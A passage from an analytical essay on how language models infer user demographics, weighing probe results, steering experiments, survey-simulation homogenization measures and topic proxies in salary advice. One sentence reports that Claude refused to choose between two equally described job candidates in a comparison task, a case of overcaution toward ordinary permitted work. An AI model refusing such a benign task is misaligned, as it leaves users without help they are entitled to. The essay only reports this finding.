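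*Reading Between the Prompts* concludes that stereotypical topics can overwrite a model's knowledge of a user's gender. The last column of the table is evidence against this for Llama. In the same conversations where its probe predicted "man" 38.6 percent of the time, Llama correctly answered that the user was a woman for 97.6 percent of the users, and it never answered that one was a man. The topics had changed the activations that the probe reads, but Llama could still use the gender stated in the greeting to answer a direct question.

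### How much a hobby should count

Some influence of a hobby on the inferred gender would be reasonable even after a user has stated a gender. People occasionally misstate it, for example when they are joking, role-playing or typing for someone else. Suppose a user says "I'm a man", which is 99 times likelier to come from a man than from a woman. The user then mentions a hobby that is 3 times likelier to come from a woman. If the odds were even at first, Bayes' rule multiplies them by each piece of evidence:

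1 × 99 × 1/3 = 33

The odds are 33 to 1 that the user is a man, a probability of about 97 percent. The hobby lowered this from 99 percent, a change that should hardly affect any answer.

Six such hobbies might not reverse the conclusion, because hobbies aren't independent evidence. A man who sews is more likely than other men to knit, so the second hobby is weaker evidence than the first. If all six were independent, they would favor a woman by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, and the odds would be about 7 to 1 that the user is a woman. If the first hobby counts for a factor of 3 and the other five for 1.2 each, the odds are still about 13 to 1 that the user is a man. The factor of 99 for the user's statement is probably also too low, since few women introduce themselves as men.

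A model that treated the users in the experiment as ordinary people would therefore have good reason to believe what they said about themselves. But the users aren't ordinary, because the researchers drew all six of their topics at random from a list of stereotypes about one group. Few real men or women would have such a conversation.

Language models can apply Bayes' rule to evidence about a person when asked for numerical estimates. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, then were told that one of them had recently performed surgery and estimated again. Their second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own assumptions. In at least 99 percent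 of trials, they assumed that no nurses perform surgery, which meant that the person who had performed it must be the doctor, regardless of gender.

The order of the questions still mattered. When Claude first had to estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it was 100 percent certain in all 210 trials, but when that question came last, its median estimate was 95 percent. Both models also judged a person harshly for making the same kind of estimate they had made. If chatbots treat inferences from gender as offensive, that might help explain why they rarely tell users what group the users seem to belong to. But the experiment was about strangers in a story, and the models had to state every probability.

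### Why probe votes are not probabilities

Llama's 38.6 percent is the share of probe votes for "man", and each vote goes to whichever class scores highest. The 3 percent in the odds example is the probability of the wrong gender, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that the model overrates hobbies more than tenfold. A perfect probe would never vote for "man" if the model gave "woman" a probability of 97 percent in every conversation, but it would vote for "man" every time if the model gave "woman" 49 percent and "man" 51 percent.

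The share also pools votes across conversations and layers. Each pairing of a stated gender with a set of topics had 250 conversations, each with votes from five layers. A result near 40 percent could mean that the probe was wrong at every layer in four out of ten conversations, which would suggest that the model had changed its view of some users. It could also mean that the probe was wrong at two of the five layers in every conversation, which would suggest that information about the topics is stronger in some layers than in others.

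The probe could report a probability instead of a vote, but this would be the classifier's own confidence, based on the greetings it was trained on. To estimate the probability the model assigns to each gender, researchers would need a measure that they had checked against the model's behavior. Surprisal comes closer because it uses the model's own probabilities for words. Llama did worse on that measure. When men discussed female topics, "woman" or an equivalent word was the most likely continuation in 69.2 percent of conversations. But the figure was already 36.4 percent when men discussed neutral topics, so the stereotypes can account for only about half of the 69.2 percent.

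### Two categories in conflict

Nadia had to revise a category because of something Walter had done. In these clashes, the user's gender is also a category, and the researchers chose the hobbies because they suggest another, so the probe's output is a category either way. A model that classified the user as a man in every conversation could still predict that he would behave like a typical man.

Suppose a man says he designs clothes and asks what to do next weekend. A model at the individuated end would suggest a fabric market because he designs clothes, and his gender would hardly affect the answer. A model that had switched his category to "woman" might suggest the same market because it associates such places with women. A model that had kept the category "man" might suggest a football match. The gender probe would count the third model as a success, although only its suggestion has nothing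 to do with what he said.

Recategorization could also look like an error. A model might sensibly replace "man" with "fashion designer", which isn't one of the probe's classes. If the activations for fashion designers are closer to those for women, the probe may output "woman" even though the model still represents the user as a man.

How easily one category displaces another also depends on the categories involved. When users who had said they were Black discussed stereotypically White topics, Gemma's probe still classified them as Black 97 percent of the time. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in movie recommendations. Of the nine kinds of demographic cue they tested, only cues suggesting a White user changed none of the five models' recommendations. The models may treat White users as the default,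 or people of all groups may write about these topics, which would make the topics weak evidence that a user is White.

### Greetings, topics and the default child

The probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* classified every greeting correctly from the middle layers onward, but a search for words such as "woman" would do as well. Their results on stereotypical topics are more informative. The greetings never mention miso soup, so a classifier that had learned only their wording would have no basis for linking it to Asian users. The objection that a probe may only be detecting wording is therefore weaker here than for probes trained on role-played conversations, which contain stereotypes.

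However, a probe trained only on greetings may respond unpredictably to other text. In neutral conversations, which contain no hint of the user's age, the age probe predicted "child" every time for Gemma, 90 percent of the time for Llama and only 1 percent of the time for OLMo. If Gemma and Llama represented these users as children, a word for a child should usually be the most likely continuation too. For Llama, it was in only about 10 percent of neutral conversations. Surprisal can't settle the question for Gemma, because words for a child, a teenager and an older adult each came out as most likely in more than 80 percent of conversations, which is possible only if they often tied.

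The templates may be partly responsible, since "I am really into watching movies" is the kind of simple sentence a child might write. The activations in a long conversation may also differ from those after a greeting in a way that happens to raise the probe's score for "child". Either way, a prediction of "child" after stereotypical topics means little unless it is compared with predictions after neutral conversations, as the researchers did.

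A user's style can also influence a probe about as much as a statement does. The forum post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* measured how far edits to a user's messages moved several probes, relative to random edits. For education, complex grammar scored 7.2 on this scale and an explicit statement scored 6.8. A person would give "I left school at fifteen" far more weight than a few long sentences. The post also found that a probe for the user's mood partly detected the emotional tone of the whole conversation.

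### Restoring an identity and removing one

The researchers also used the probes for steering, to see whether they could undo the effect of the stereotypes. For men who had discussed female topics with Llama, steering towards the stated group raised the share of conversations in which a word for a man was the most likely continuation from 31 to 100 percent. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports that the stated group came first in more than 77 percent of conversations for all models, but its detailed results include lower figures, such as 53 to 55 percent for non-binary users of Llama.

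When users had stated no identity, the researchers steered the models towards the "no information" class, which should have made them neutral again. Instead, the answers to indirect questions often mentioned the stereotyped group more than before. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, the share of Llama's answers that mentioned a Hispanic identity rose from 34 to 42 percent. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hello, how are you?", so its direction may represent a plain greeting. Adding that direction doesn't remove what the model has inferred from the topics.

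Yan and colleagues removed a direction instead of adding one. They compared activations in matched conversations with and without demographic cues and took the average difference as the direction v. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activations h with

h − (v · h)v

where v has length 1. This removes whatever part of h lies along v. In some models it suppressed the effect of a cue on recommendations at least as well as an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. But whether it could remove one category's influence without disturbing another depended heavily on the model and the category.

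Neither method makes a model treat the user as an individual. In one example, a man had talked with Gemma about stereotypically female hobbies such as clothing design, and the researchers asked for a story about him doing his favorite hobby. In the versions they published, with different amounts of steering towards "male", the hero was a man who did woodwork, gardened, painted or built models, until very strong steering turned the text into nonsense. Steering got the user's gender right, but the model still didn't use what he had said about himself, as none of the stories mentions designing clothes.

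### When a different person takes over

Changing the user partway through a conversation is a stronger test of whether a model can give up a category. The project that built the age probes for Llama-3.2-3B included such a test. Another chatbot wrote conversations with five user messages each, the first two from a user in one age group and the last three from a user in another. There were four conversations for each of the twelve possible changes of age group. In one version the user announced the change, for example when a child said that his mother was taking over the computer.

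After an announcement, the probe's prediction switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without one, the switch took zero to two turns on average, depending on the new group, and was immediate for adolescents. This suggests the first age category isn't very persistent in this model, at least after only two messages.

However, the result may reflect the latest message more than the user model. In one conversation, a child's messages about a teddy bear are followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines. A probe that responds mainly to recent words would switch to "adult" even if the model had no lasting view of the user. A better test would then add a message that anyone could send, such as a question about the weather, and check whether the probe still chose "adult".

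A model should also handle a change of user differently from recategorization. Nadia had to reinterpret what she already knew about Walter when she learned about his career, but when a mother takes over from her child, the model should discard its information about the child. Advice about the mother's weekend plans shouldn't be based on her child's love of dinosaurs.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can discard context in this way. They joined the openings of separate conversations, including chats between people with assigned personas, into one session. At every turn, ten models had to decide whether the user had changed the topic and list the earlier turns that were still relevant (none, after a switch).

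Models that detected a switch didn't always drop the old context. Of the ten models, GPT-4o mini was the best at detecting switches in the persona chats without an explicit cue, with an F1 score of 0.81, yet it listed at least one earlier turn as relevant after every switch. GPT-4o detected switches less well, with a score of 0.62, but kept old context only 4 percent of the time. In a separate test with questions and answers on various topics, most models were worse at detecting switches that came later. The task was to spot a new topic, though, and a model might do better or worse at spotting a new person.

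### Old statements and new ones

Users sometimes correct their own earlier statements. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied this in eight models with dialogues about bookings and similar tasks, in which a user might ask for a table for four and later change it to six. After the change, probes could recover each number from the activations at the place where the user had mentioned it. When the model was about to act, probes could identify which number was current with only 48 to 58 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

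The researchers then blocked the old or the new mention to see how much each model's choice depended on it. Right after a correction, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models depended about equally on both, and the other four depended more on the old one. If a user's identity works the same way, a first impression could regain influence after a correction, even though the model responded properly at first. The comparison may not hold, because booking details are short and exact, while hints about identity are usually spread over many messages.

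These findings may explain Llama's behavior in the gender clashes. The greeting remains available where the user wrote it, so a direct question can retrieve it. Without such a question, the activations at the end of the conversation may reflect the recent topics more strongly than the greeting. Larger models may handle such conflicts better. In another test by Dokme and Heck, models saw pairs of nearly identical dialogues and had to choose the current value in both. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 3 percent of the pairs, and a Llama model with 70 billion succeeded on 72 percent.

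Individuating information can lose its influence too. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models follow preferences that users stated earlier in a conversation. The models followed them less as the conversation went on, and even advanced models had trouble within the first ten turns. Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences helped more than having it criticize its own answer or reason step by step, so the information was probably still available. Models could therefore rely more on categories in long conversations, because a user may mention a personal fact only once, while vocabulary and spelling hint at the user's age or education in every message.

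### Order effects

In every conversation in *Reading Between the Prompts* where a user's stated identity conflicted with the stereotypes, the user stated the identity before discussing the stereotypical topics. The topics may have influenced the probe only because of the stereotypes, or partly because they were more recent. Reversing the order would help separate these explanations. If users discussed six hobbies stereotyped as female and then said they were men, a probe that favors recent text should nearly always classify them as men.

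Experiments on people often find that early information has more influence than later information. In 1946, Solomon Asch described a person to participants with a list of adjectives, and they formed better impressions when the favorable ones came first. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested the same effect with 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six adjectives, but one list began with the three positive ones and the other with the three negative ones.

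The three chatbots showed no consistent preference when they compared the candidates directly. In 65.5 percent of cases, ChatGPT chose the candidate whose positive adjectives came first, while Gemini was evenly split and Claude refused to choose. When they rated candidates separately, ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both the same score. Where the scores differed, all three models tended to favor the candidate whose positive adjectives came last. Gemini did so in 59 percent of all pairs and favored the other candidate in 1.5 percent.

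This is the opposite of Asch's result, but it doesn't test Brewer's prediction that a perceiver's first category directs the search for later categories, because all six adjectives describe personal traits and none assigns the candidate to a group.

Models also make more general errors when they update beliefs over several turns. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with Bayes' rule after each new piece of evidence. When estimating the bias of a coin, smaller models often changed their estimates too little and larger ones too much. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in long strategic games, models' belief changes became less similar to those of a Bayesian reasoner, both in the beliefs read from their activations and in those they stated. A model that keeps the category it first assigned to a user may therefore have a general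 difficulty with updating, unrelated to social groups.

In another *BayesBench* task, the models were given a user's ratings of up to 50 movies, with the titles removed, and inferred which of four types of taste the user had. They then predicted the user's rating of another movie. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. A chatbot could likewise replace a wrong category with the right one and still give the user unsuitable answers.

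## How a demographic profile pulls answers towards the group average

A user's category affects the user only if it changes what the model says. To measure such changes, Zhong and colleagues had language models answer a survey on behalf of people who had already taken it. They could then compare the models' answers with each person's own answers and with the typical answers of that person's group.

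### Answering a survey for someone else

The study used 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll about religion, politics, trust and similar matters. Seven models answered 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics, under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the user. In the second, it received a profile listing the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation of up to five turns in which a simulated user with that profile asked for career or investment advice.

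The instructions also differed. Without user information, the prompt asked for the model's own "general perspective". With a profile, it told the model to act as a chatbot that tailors its answers to the user's situation, but some questions still asked where "your opinion" falls, which left unclear whose opinion to give. With a dialogue, it told the model to adopt the user's perspective and began the request with "Assume you are me". A difference in answers between the profile and the dialogue may therefore come from how the model learned about the user or from the dialogue prompt's clearer instruction about whose opinion to give.

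### Three measures of closeness to the group

The study's group centroid is the set of median human answers to each question within a group, such as everyone in one age band. The distance between two sets of answers is the square root of the summed squared differences. The homogenization rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers are closer to the group centroid than the respondent's own answers are. Zhong and colleagues calculated this rate separately for each of the six attributes and averaged the results.

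Centroid pull is the distance from the model's answers to the group's centroid minus the distance from the respondent's own answers to it, averaged over respondents. A negative value means that the model's answers are closer to the centroid, on average, than the respondents' own. The variance ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group divided by the standard deviation of the people's own answers. A ratio below 1 means that the model makes the group's members look more alike than they are.

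Suppose Walter took a survey with four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and answered 9, 2, 6 and 3. The medians for people his age are 6, 4, 6 and 5. His distance from the centroid is √(3² + 2² + 0² + 2²), or 4.12. Four models then try to answer for him:

| Model's answers | Distance from centroid | Distance from Walter | Centroid pull | Counts as homogenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 6, 3 | 4.12 | 0 | 0 | No |
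| 8, 3, 6, 4 | 2.45 | 1.73 | −1.67 | Yes |
| 6, 5, 7, 5 | 1.41 | 4.80 | −2.71 | Yes |
| 2, 7, 6, 8 | 5.83 | 9.95 | +1.71 | No |

The second model's largely accurate answers about Walter count as homogenized, but the fourth model's answers, which are badly wrong on three of the four questions, do not. Any mixture of the group centroid and Walter's true answers lies between the two, so it counts as homogenized whether the evidence weight is 0.2 or 0.8. The rate therefore can't measure how far along Fiske and Neuberg's continuum a model is.

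### What the seven models answered

Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a respondent's 55 answers and the model's, averaged over respondents. The table gives accuracy in each condition. It also gives the homogenization rate in percent, with the two kinds of dialogue combined.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: career dialogue | Accuracy: investment dialogue | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue |
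|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 0.552 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.577 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 83.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
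| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.574 | 80.8 | 32.4 |

A demographic profile made five of the seven models more accurate. It also raised the homogenization rate of six of the seven above the 50 percent that Zhong and colleagues use as the human baseline. The larger model had the higher rate in both the Llama and Qwen families. With dialogue, the rate fell in every model. The researchers conclude that a profile improves accuracy by replacing the individual with a group prototype, and that a conversation partly reverses this because it contains evidence about the individual.

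The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. Some survey questions get high answers from nearly everyone and others get low ones, so a model can achieve a good correlation just by knowing which are which. Walter's answers correlate at 0.88 with the medians for his age group. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that such a correlation can be high even for a model that predicts the same answers for everyone. GPT-5.1 predicted the same answers for everyone when it had no user information, and it scored 0.584. Adding the profile raised its score by only 0.029. Llama-3.1-70B gained far more from the profile, but mostly because its answers without one were so poor.

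### What a good guess looks like

The best guess about someone known only by their group is the group average, as with Nadia's estimate before she had seen any exercises. Yang (2026) states this formally for squared errors in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*. The same principle applies to the medians that Zhong and colleagues use, which minimize the average absolute error instead.

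A well-informed model that sees only a profile should therefore have a high homogenization rate. The human baseline is 50 percent because it compares each respondent with another person from the same group, and either of the two is equally likely to be closer to the centroid. A model could match that baseline by answering like a randomly chosen group member, but its errors would be larger than if it always gave the group average. Suppose answers among people Walter's age have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. A model that always answers 6 has an expected squared error of 4, while one that copies a random person of that age has an expected squared error of 8.

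Good guesses vary less than the answers they predict, so a low variance ratio isn't a fault in itself. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which descriptions of people explained less than 10 percent of the variation in their answers on many tasks. If the rest of a profile explained 10 percent of the variation within a group, the standard deviation of ideal guesses would be √0.10, or about 0.32, times that of the human answers. With a profile, the seven models' ratios ranged from 0.485 to 1.037, so by this standard their answers varied too much.

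Zhong and colleagues also argue that models aren't simply optimizing for accuracy, because the demographic profile made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate while the model's homogenization rate was 69.4 percent. But a model that optimized for accuracy and failed could produce the same result.

To test whether the profiles caused the homogenization, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. In five models, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates for all six attributes. It was significantly higher for three attributes in Qwen2.5-7B and for only one in Llama-3.1-8B. So most of the models used the profile to move towards the right group, which is a reasonable way to predict answers.

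The test doesn't show how much of the rate depends on the group. GPT-5.1's rate was on average 5.43 standard deviations above the shuffled average. If the shuffled rates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, GPT-5.1 would still have scored about 75 percent with the wrong groups. A model can get close to every group's centroid by giving moderate answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "I default to a middle option" when answering a question about confidence in elections. Zhong and colleagues report a rate of about 50 percent for models without user information, which suggests that the profile matters more than the 75 percent figure implies, but they don't break the 50 percent rate down by model.

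Another of the paper's measures, bias amplification, is better evidence of stereotyping. It divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance between those groups in people's answers. A model that reproduced the true group averages would score about 1. When given a profile, four models scored between 1.40 and 1.77, so they exaggerated the differences between groups. Of Nadia's three faults, this is the one of having the wrong group means. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so it didn't exaggerate group differences despite its high homogenization rate.

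### What the simulated dialogues contained

A model that moves from the group towards the individuated end should become more accurate as its homogenization falls. GPT-5.1's homogenization fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.613 with a profile to 0.539 after career dialogues and 0.574 after investment dialogues. Both post-dialogue figures are lower than the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the user. DeepSeek-V3, which had the second-largest fall in homogenization, also did worse after dialogue than with no information.

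Correlation is an imperfect test of this because it ignores whether all of a model's answers are too high or too low. The distance between the model's answers and the respondent's own would be a better test. Still, the dialogues gave the models little opportunity to get closer to the respondents, because GPT-5 wrote the user's messages from the demographic profile, not from the respondent's survey answers. In one example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The respondent is real, but GPT-5 invented the question to suit someone of his age and occupation. Anything it suggests about his attitude to money or risk comes from his categories, so details in the dialogue that look like individuating information tell the model nothing new about his values.

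The fall in homogenization may therefore be closer to the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details make people rely less on useful information. Bias amplification fell in all seven models after dialogue, and only two still exaggerated the differences between groups. Dilution would produce this result because it brings predictions for different groups closer together.

A model could also lower the rate by using a finer category. The clerk's published profile gives only his continent, but the dialogue names his country. A model that answered like a typical Serbian might move away from the European centroid and appear less stereotyped, although it had only recategorized him. Plain mistakes have the same effect. After one investment dialogue, Llama-3.1-8B chose the option for "a great deal" of confidence in elections, then explained that it would rate its confidence as "None at all".

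The other measures don't show a general move towards individuality. After dialogue, the variance ratio fell in six of the seven models, so answers within a group became more alike. GPT-5.1 was the exception, rising from 0.554 to 0.687. Centroid pull became stronger in five models. In DeepSeek-V3 it went from −8.02 to −8.60 while the homogenization rate halved. For both to be true, the 40 percent of answers that still counted as homogenized would have to be, on average, more than 21 units closer to the centroid than the respondents' own. That is hard to believe because many of the questions have only a few possible answers, so the researchers may have calculated the two measures differently.

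### Shorter and longer dialogues

Zhong and colleagues also cut the career dialogues short for 200 respondents and measured the homogenization rate again, in percent:

| Model | Profile only | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 56.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 72.9 |

The paper argues that evidence about the individual builds up over the conversation until it overrides the group prototype. In support, it notes that the first message contained 71 percent of the demographic keywords, while the user's total words grew from 25 after one turn to 172 after five. But GPT-5 also invented those extra words, so a model that gave them more weight would produce less group-like answers without learning anything about the respondent.

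A gradual build-up of evidence also doesn't easily explain GPT-5.1's sudden drop. Only the complete dialogues included the last two turns, and something in those turns may have changed how the model interpreted its task. Measuring accuracy at each dialogue length would help distinguish these explanations, because answers should become more accurate as real evidence about a person accumulates.

### Real conversations and remembered values

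Zhong and colleagues checked the result on real users with 80 conversations from the collection described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). These conversations may well contain individuating information, since Kirk and colleagues asked participants to discuss their values or controversial subjects in some of them. In all four models tested, answers based on the conversation were further from the group centroids than answers based on a profile, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

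However, the researchers couldn't tell from the conversations whether the models' answers had moved closer to the users' own. Kirk and colleagues had asked participants about their background and how they wanted AI to behave, and to describe their values in their own words, but hadn't asked them the World Values Survey questions. Participants' descriptions of their values could provide a rough check. For example, raters could judge which of two sets of answers better fits a participant's description.

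Zhong and colleagues used evidence about respondents' values in only one small experiment. They added short statements to the demographic profile, such as that the user strongly values family, and presented them as the model's memories of the user. The statements came from the respondent's own survey answers. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the statements made the model more confident about the respondent's group by giving it further clues. They call the result preliminary because they tested only one model and did not test the statements without the profile.

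The rate could also have risen because the answers improved. Suppose a model first answers 2, 7, 6 and 8 for Walter, then learns something about his values and changes its answers to 8, 3, 6 and 4. The distance between its answers and his falls from 9.95 to 1.73, but the model's answers now count as homogenized when they didn't before. The experiment reports only the homogenization rate, so we can't tell whether the answers improved or the stereotyping got stronger.

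An earlier study shows that such statements contain far more than a demographic fingerprint. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o up to 200 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had it predict 39 others. They ran one version with broad answer options and one with finer ones, and compared GPT-4o with two simple methods that use no language model:

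| Method | Correct, broad options (%) | Correct, finer options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |

The last method looks for people who gave many of the same answers to the other questions. Its success shows that a person's answers can be used to predict much about their remaining views. GPT-4o used little of that information and did worse than a method that predicts the same answers for everyone. With the finer options, it predicted answers better from demographics than from 200 facts about the person's values. Newer models may do better.

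### How much a category explains

A different measure is the share of the variation in answers that a category accounts for. This is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, so it is 0 if the groups have the same average and 1 if the groups differ and everyone within a group gives the same answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared this share in people and in four models that played survey respondents with given demographics. The models weren't talking to a user, so the results concern how models portray people in a group, which may differ from how they treat a user.

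Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. This was one of the most extreme cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of variation explained was higher than for people by a median of about 8 percentage points on the American questions and 11 on the World Values Survey questions.

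Some excess is expected when a model gives a single best guess. A model that always answered with the correct group average would give everyone in a group the same answer, so the category would explain all the variation in its answers. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng also asked for a probability for every possible answer, which can reflect how much a group's members differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a median excess of about 10 points in both surveys.

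The models' group averages were often wrong too. On one question about government responsibility, the largest gap between education levels was under 5 percentage points among people but 74 in one model's answers. On the World Values Survey questions, a simple table of each demographic group's most common answers beat every model by at least 11 percentage points. The demographic profile therefore pulled the models' answers towards a caricature of the group, which is a clearer fault than pulling them towards its real average.

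### Predicting one person's next answer

Researchers can also have a model predict one of a person's responses from the others. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o mini did this with people's associations to images. Its predictions for different people were more alike than the people's real answers, and they were nearly as similar between groups, such as men and women, as within them.

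Group stereotypes don't explain this well, because they should have made the groups differ. The model seems to have produced much the same associations for everyone, so its predictions were neither category-based nor individuated. But the main results measure how much the predictions varied, and varied predictions can still be assigned to the wrong people.

Ahn and colleagues directly measured how well a model's predictions matched each person's answers. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then squared the correlation between what remained. This keeps a model from scoring well just by predicting which questions get high answers from nearly everyone. For GPT-4.1, the squared correlation was 0.10 percent with no description of the person, 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with a full record of earlier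 survey responses. Even the full record captured very little of the differences between people. In a related survey that asked the same people twice, about 61 percent of these differences were stable, so most of what the models missed was not random noise.

They also showed why the variance ratio can mislead. After other researchers had trained GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the predictions captured less than half as much of what distinguished one person's answers from another's.

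## Whether an inferred category changes what users are told

In their survey study, Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to tailor their answers or to adopt the user's perspective. Someone who asks a chatbot what salary to request usually gives no such instruction. If the question already states the job, education and experience, the user's age or gender shouldn't affect the answer. When the answer differs between groups, the cause may be a stereotype or a proxy.

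### Real conversations before unrelated questions

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their 2026 study of topics as proxies. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM and 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset. For the latter, 1,220 people in India and the United States chatted with a Llama model. Users in both datasets reported their own demographics. PRISM participants chose what to talk about, while about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations began with one of 560 prewritten prompts, such as a request for help with a welcome email.

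After each conversation, the researchers added questions from a benchmark that Kearney, Binns and Gal had built for *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025). The questions covered salary, government benefits, medicine, law and politics, with 50 in each domain. The salary questions described the job, employer, city, degree and experience, and asked for a single number. The others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered the questions. The researchers averaged the answers to the 50 salary questions to get one figure for each model and conversation.

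Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where salary figures differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. In the other domains, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two answers out of 50, for government benefits. By contrast, individual conversations could move the average salary by up to $20,000 and the yes-or-no answers by up to 50 percentage points.

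This contrast exaggerates how little the groups matter. A group's average smooths out hundreds or thousands of conversations, while the $20,000 separates two of the most extreme ones. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, taking pairs of PRISM users and calculating how much their salary figures differed. These are the average differences for Gemma, combining all the demographic attributes:

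| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Having different topics adds $173 to $194 to the average difference between two users' salary figures, and belonging to different groups adds $4 to $25. For two users in the same group, the average difference is $1,483 if they share a topic and $1,677 if they don't. If the salary figures follow a bell curve, the square of the average difference is proportional to the variance. Since 1,483² is about 78 percent of 1,677², topic accounts for roughly 22 percent of the variation among users in the same group. By the same calculation, group accounts for about 3 percent of the variation among users with the same topic.

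Most of the variation therefore remains between users who share both a group and a topic. Some of it may come from differences in topic within each cluster, because PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad clusters, plus one for outliers. Averaging over all attributes could also hide one that matters more than the rest.

### Whether the models knew whom they were talking to

A model that can't tell users' groups apart can't apply the right stereotype to them. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer the demographics of PRISM users from their conversations. The table compares its scores, which are roughly the percentage of correct guesses, with those from always choosing the most common group and from guessing at random:

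| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi did better on only two of the seven attributes than it would have by always guessing the most common group. It chose the majority group too often and never guessed that a user was 55 or older. Its guesses might have been better with written reasoning, which the researchers had turned off.

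A model may have inferred something about its users even when predictions of their group are no more accurate than always guessing the most common one. If something in a conversation lowers the probability that a user is White from 73 to 55 percent, "White" is still the best guess, but the lower probability could affect the model's answer.

Probes can detect weaker signals, and Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them on the activations of Gemma and Llama. The best probes reached F1 scores of around 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing gives about 0.5, and around 0.4 when all the groups were included. These scores are far below the accuracy of probes on role-played conversations. There is also no baseline for how well the groups could be predicted from wording alone.

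### What predicted the advice

To find out what did predict the answers, the researchers fitted regressions for each model, dataset and domain. The predictors were users' demographics, the topic, and measures of language such as emotion, politeness and reading ease. They used ElasticNet, a linear regression that chooses its coefficients β to minimize

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁Σ|β| + λ₂Σβ²

where y is the model's advice for a conversation and ŷ is the regression's prediction. The last two terms penalize large coefficients, which shrinks those of unhelpful predictors, often to zero.

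Topics were usually the strongest predictors. For Llama's salary advice in the Community Alignment Dataset, the regression explained 77.5 percent of the variation. Conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher suggested salaries, and conversations about tight budgets or looking for a job with lower ones. The largest coefficient was $4,218 for a topic and $84 for a demographic group. With hundreds of topics, one is likely to have a large coefficient by chance, but the average coefficient was also larger for topics ($700) than for groups ($31).

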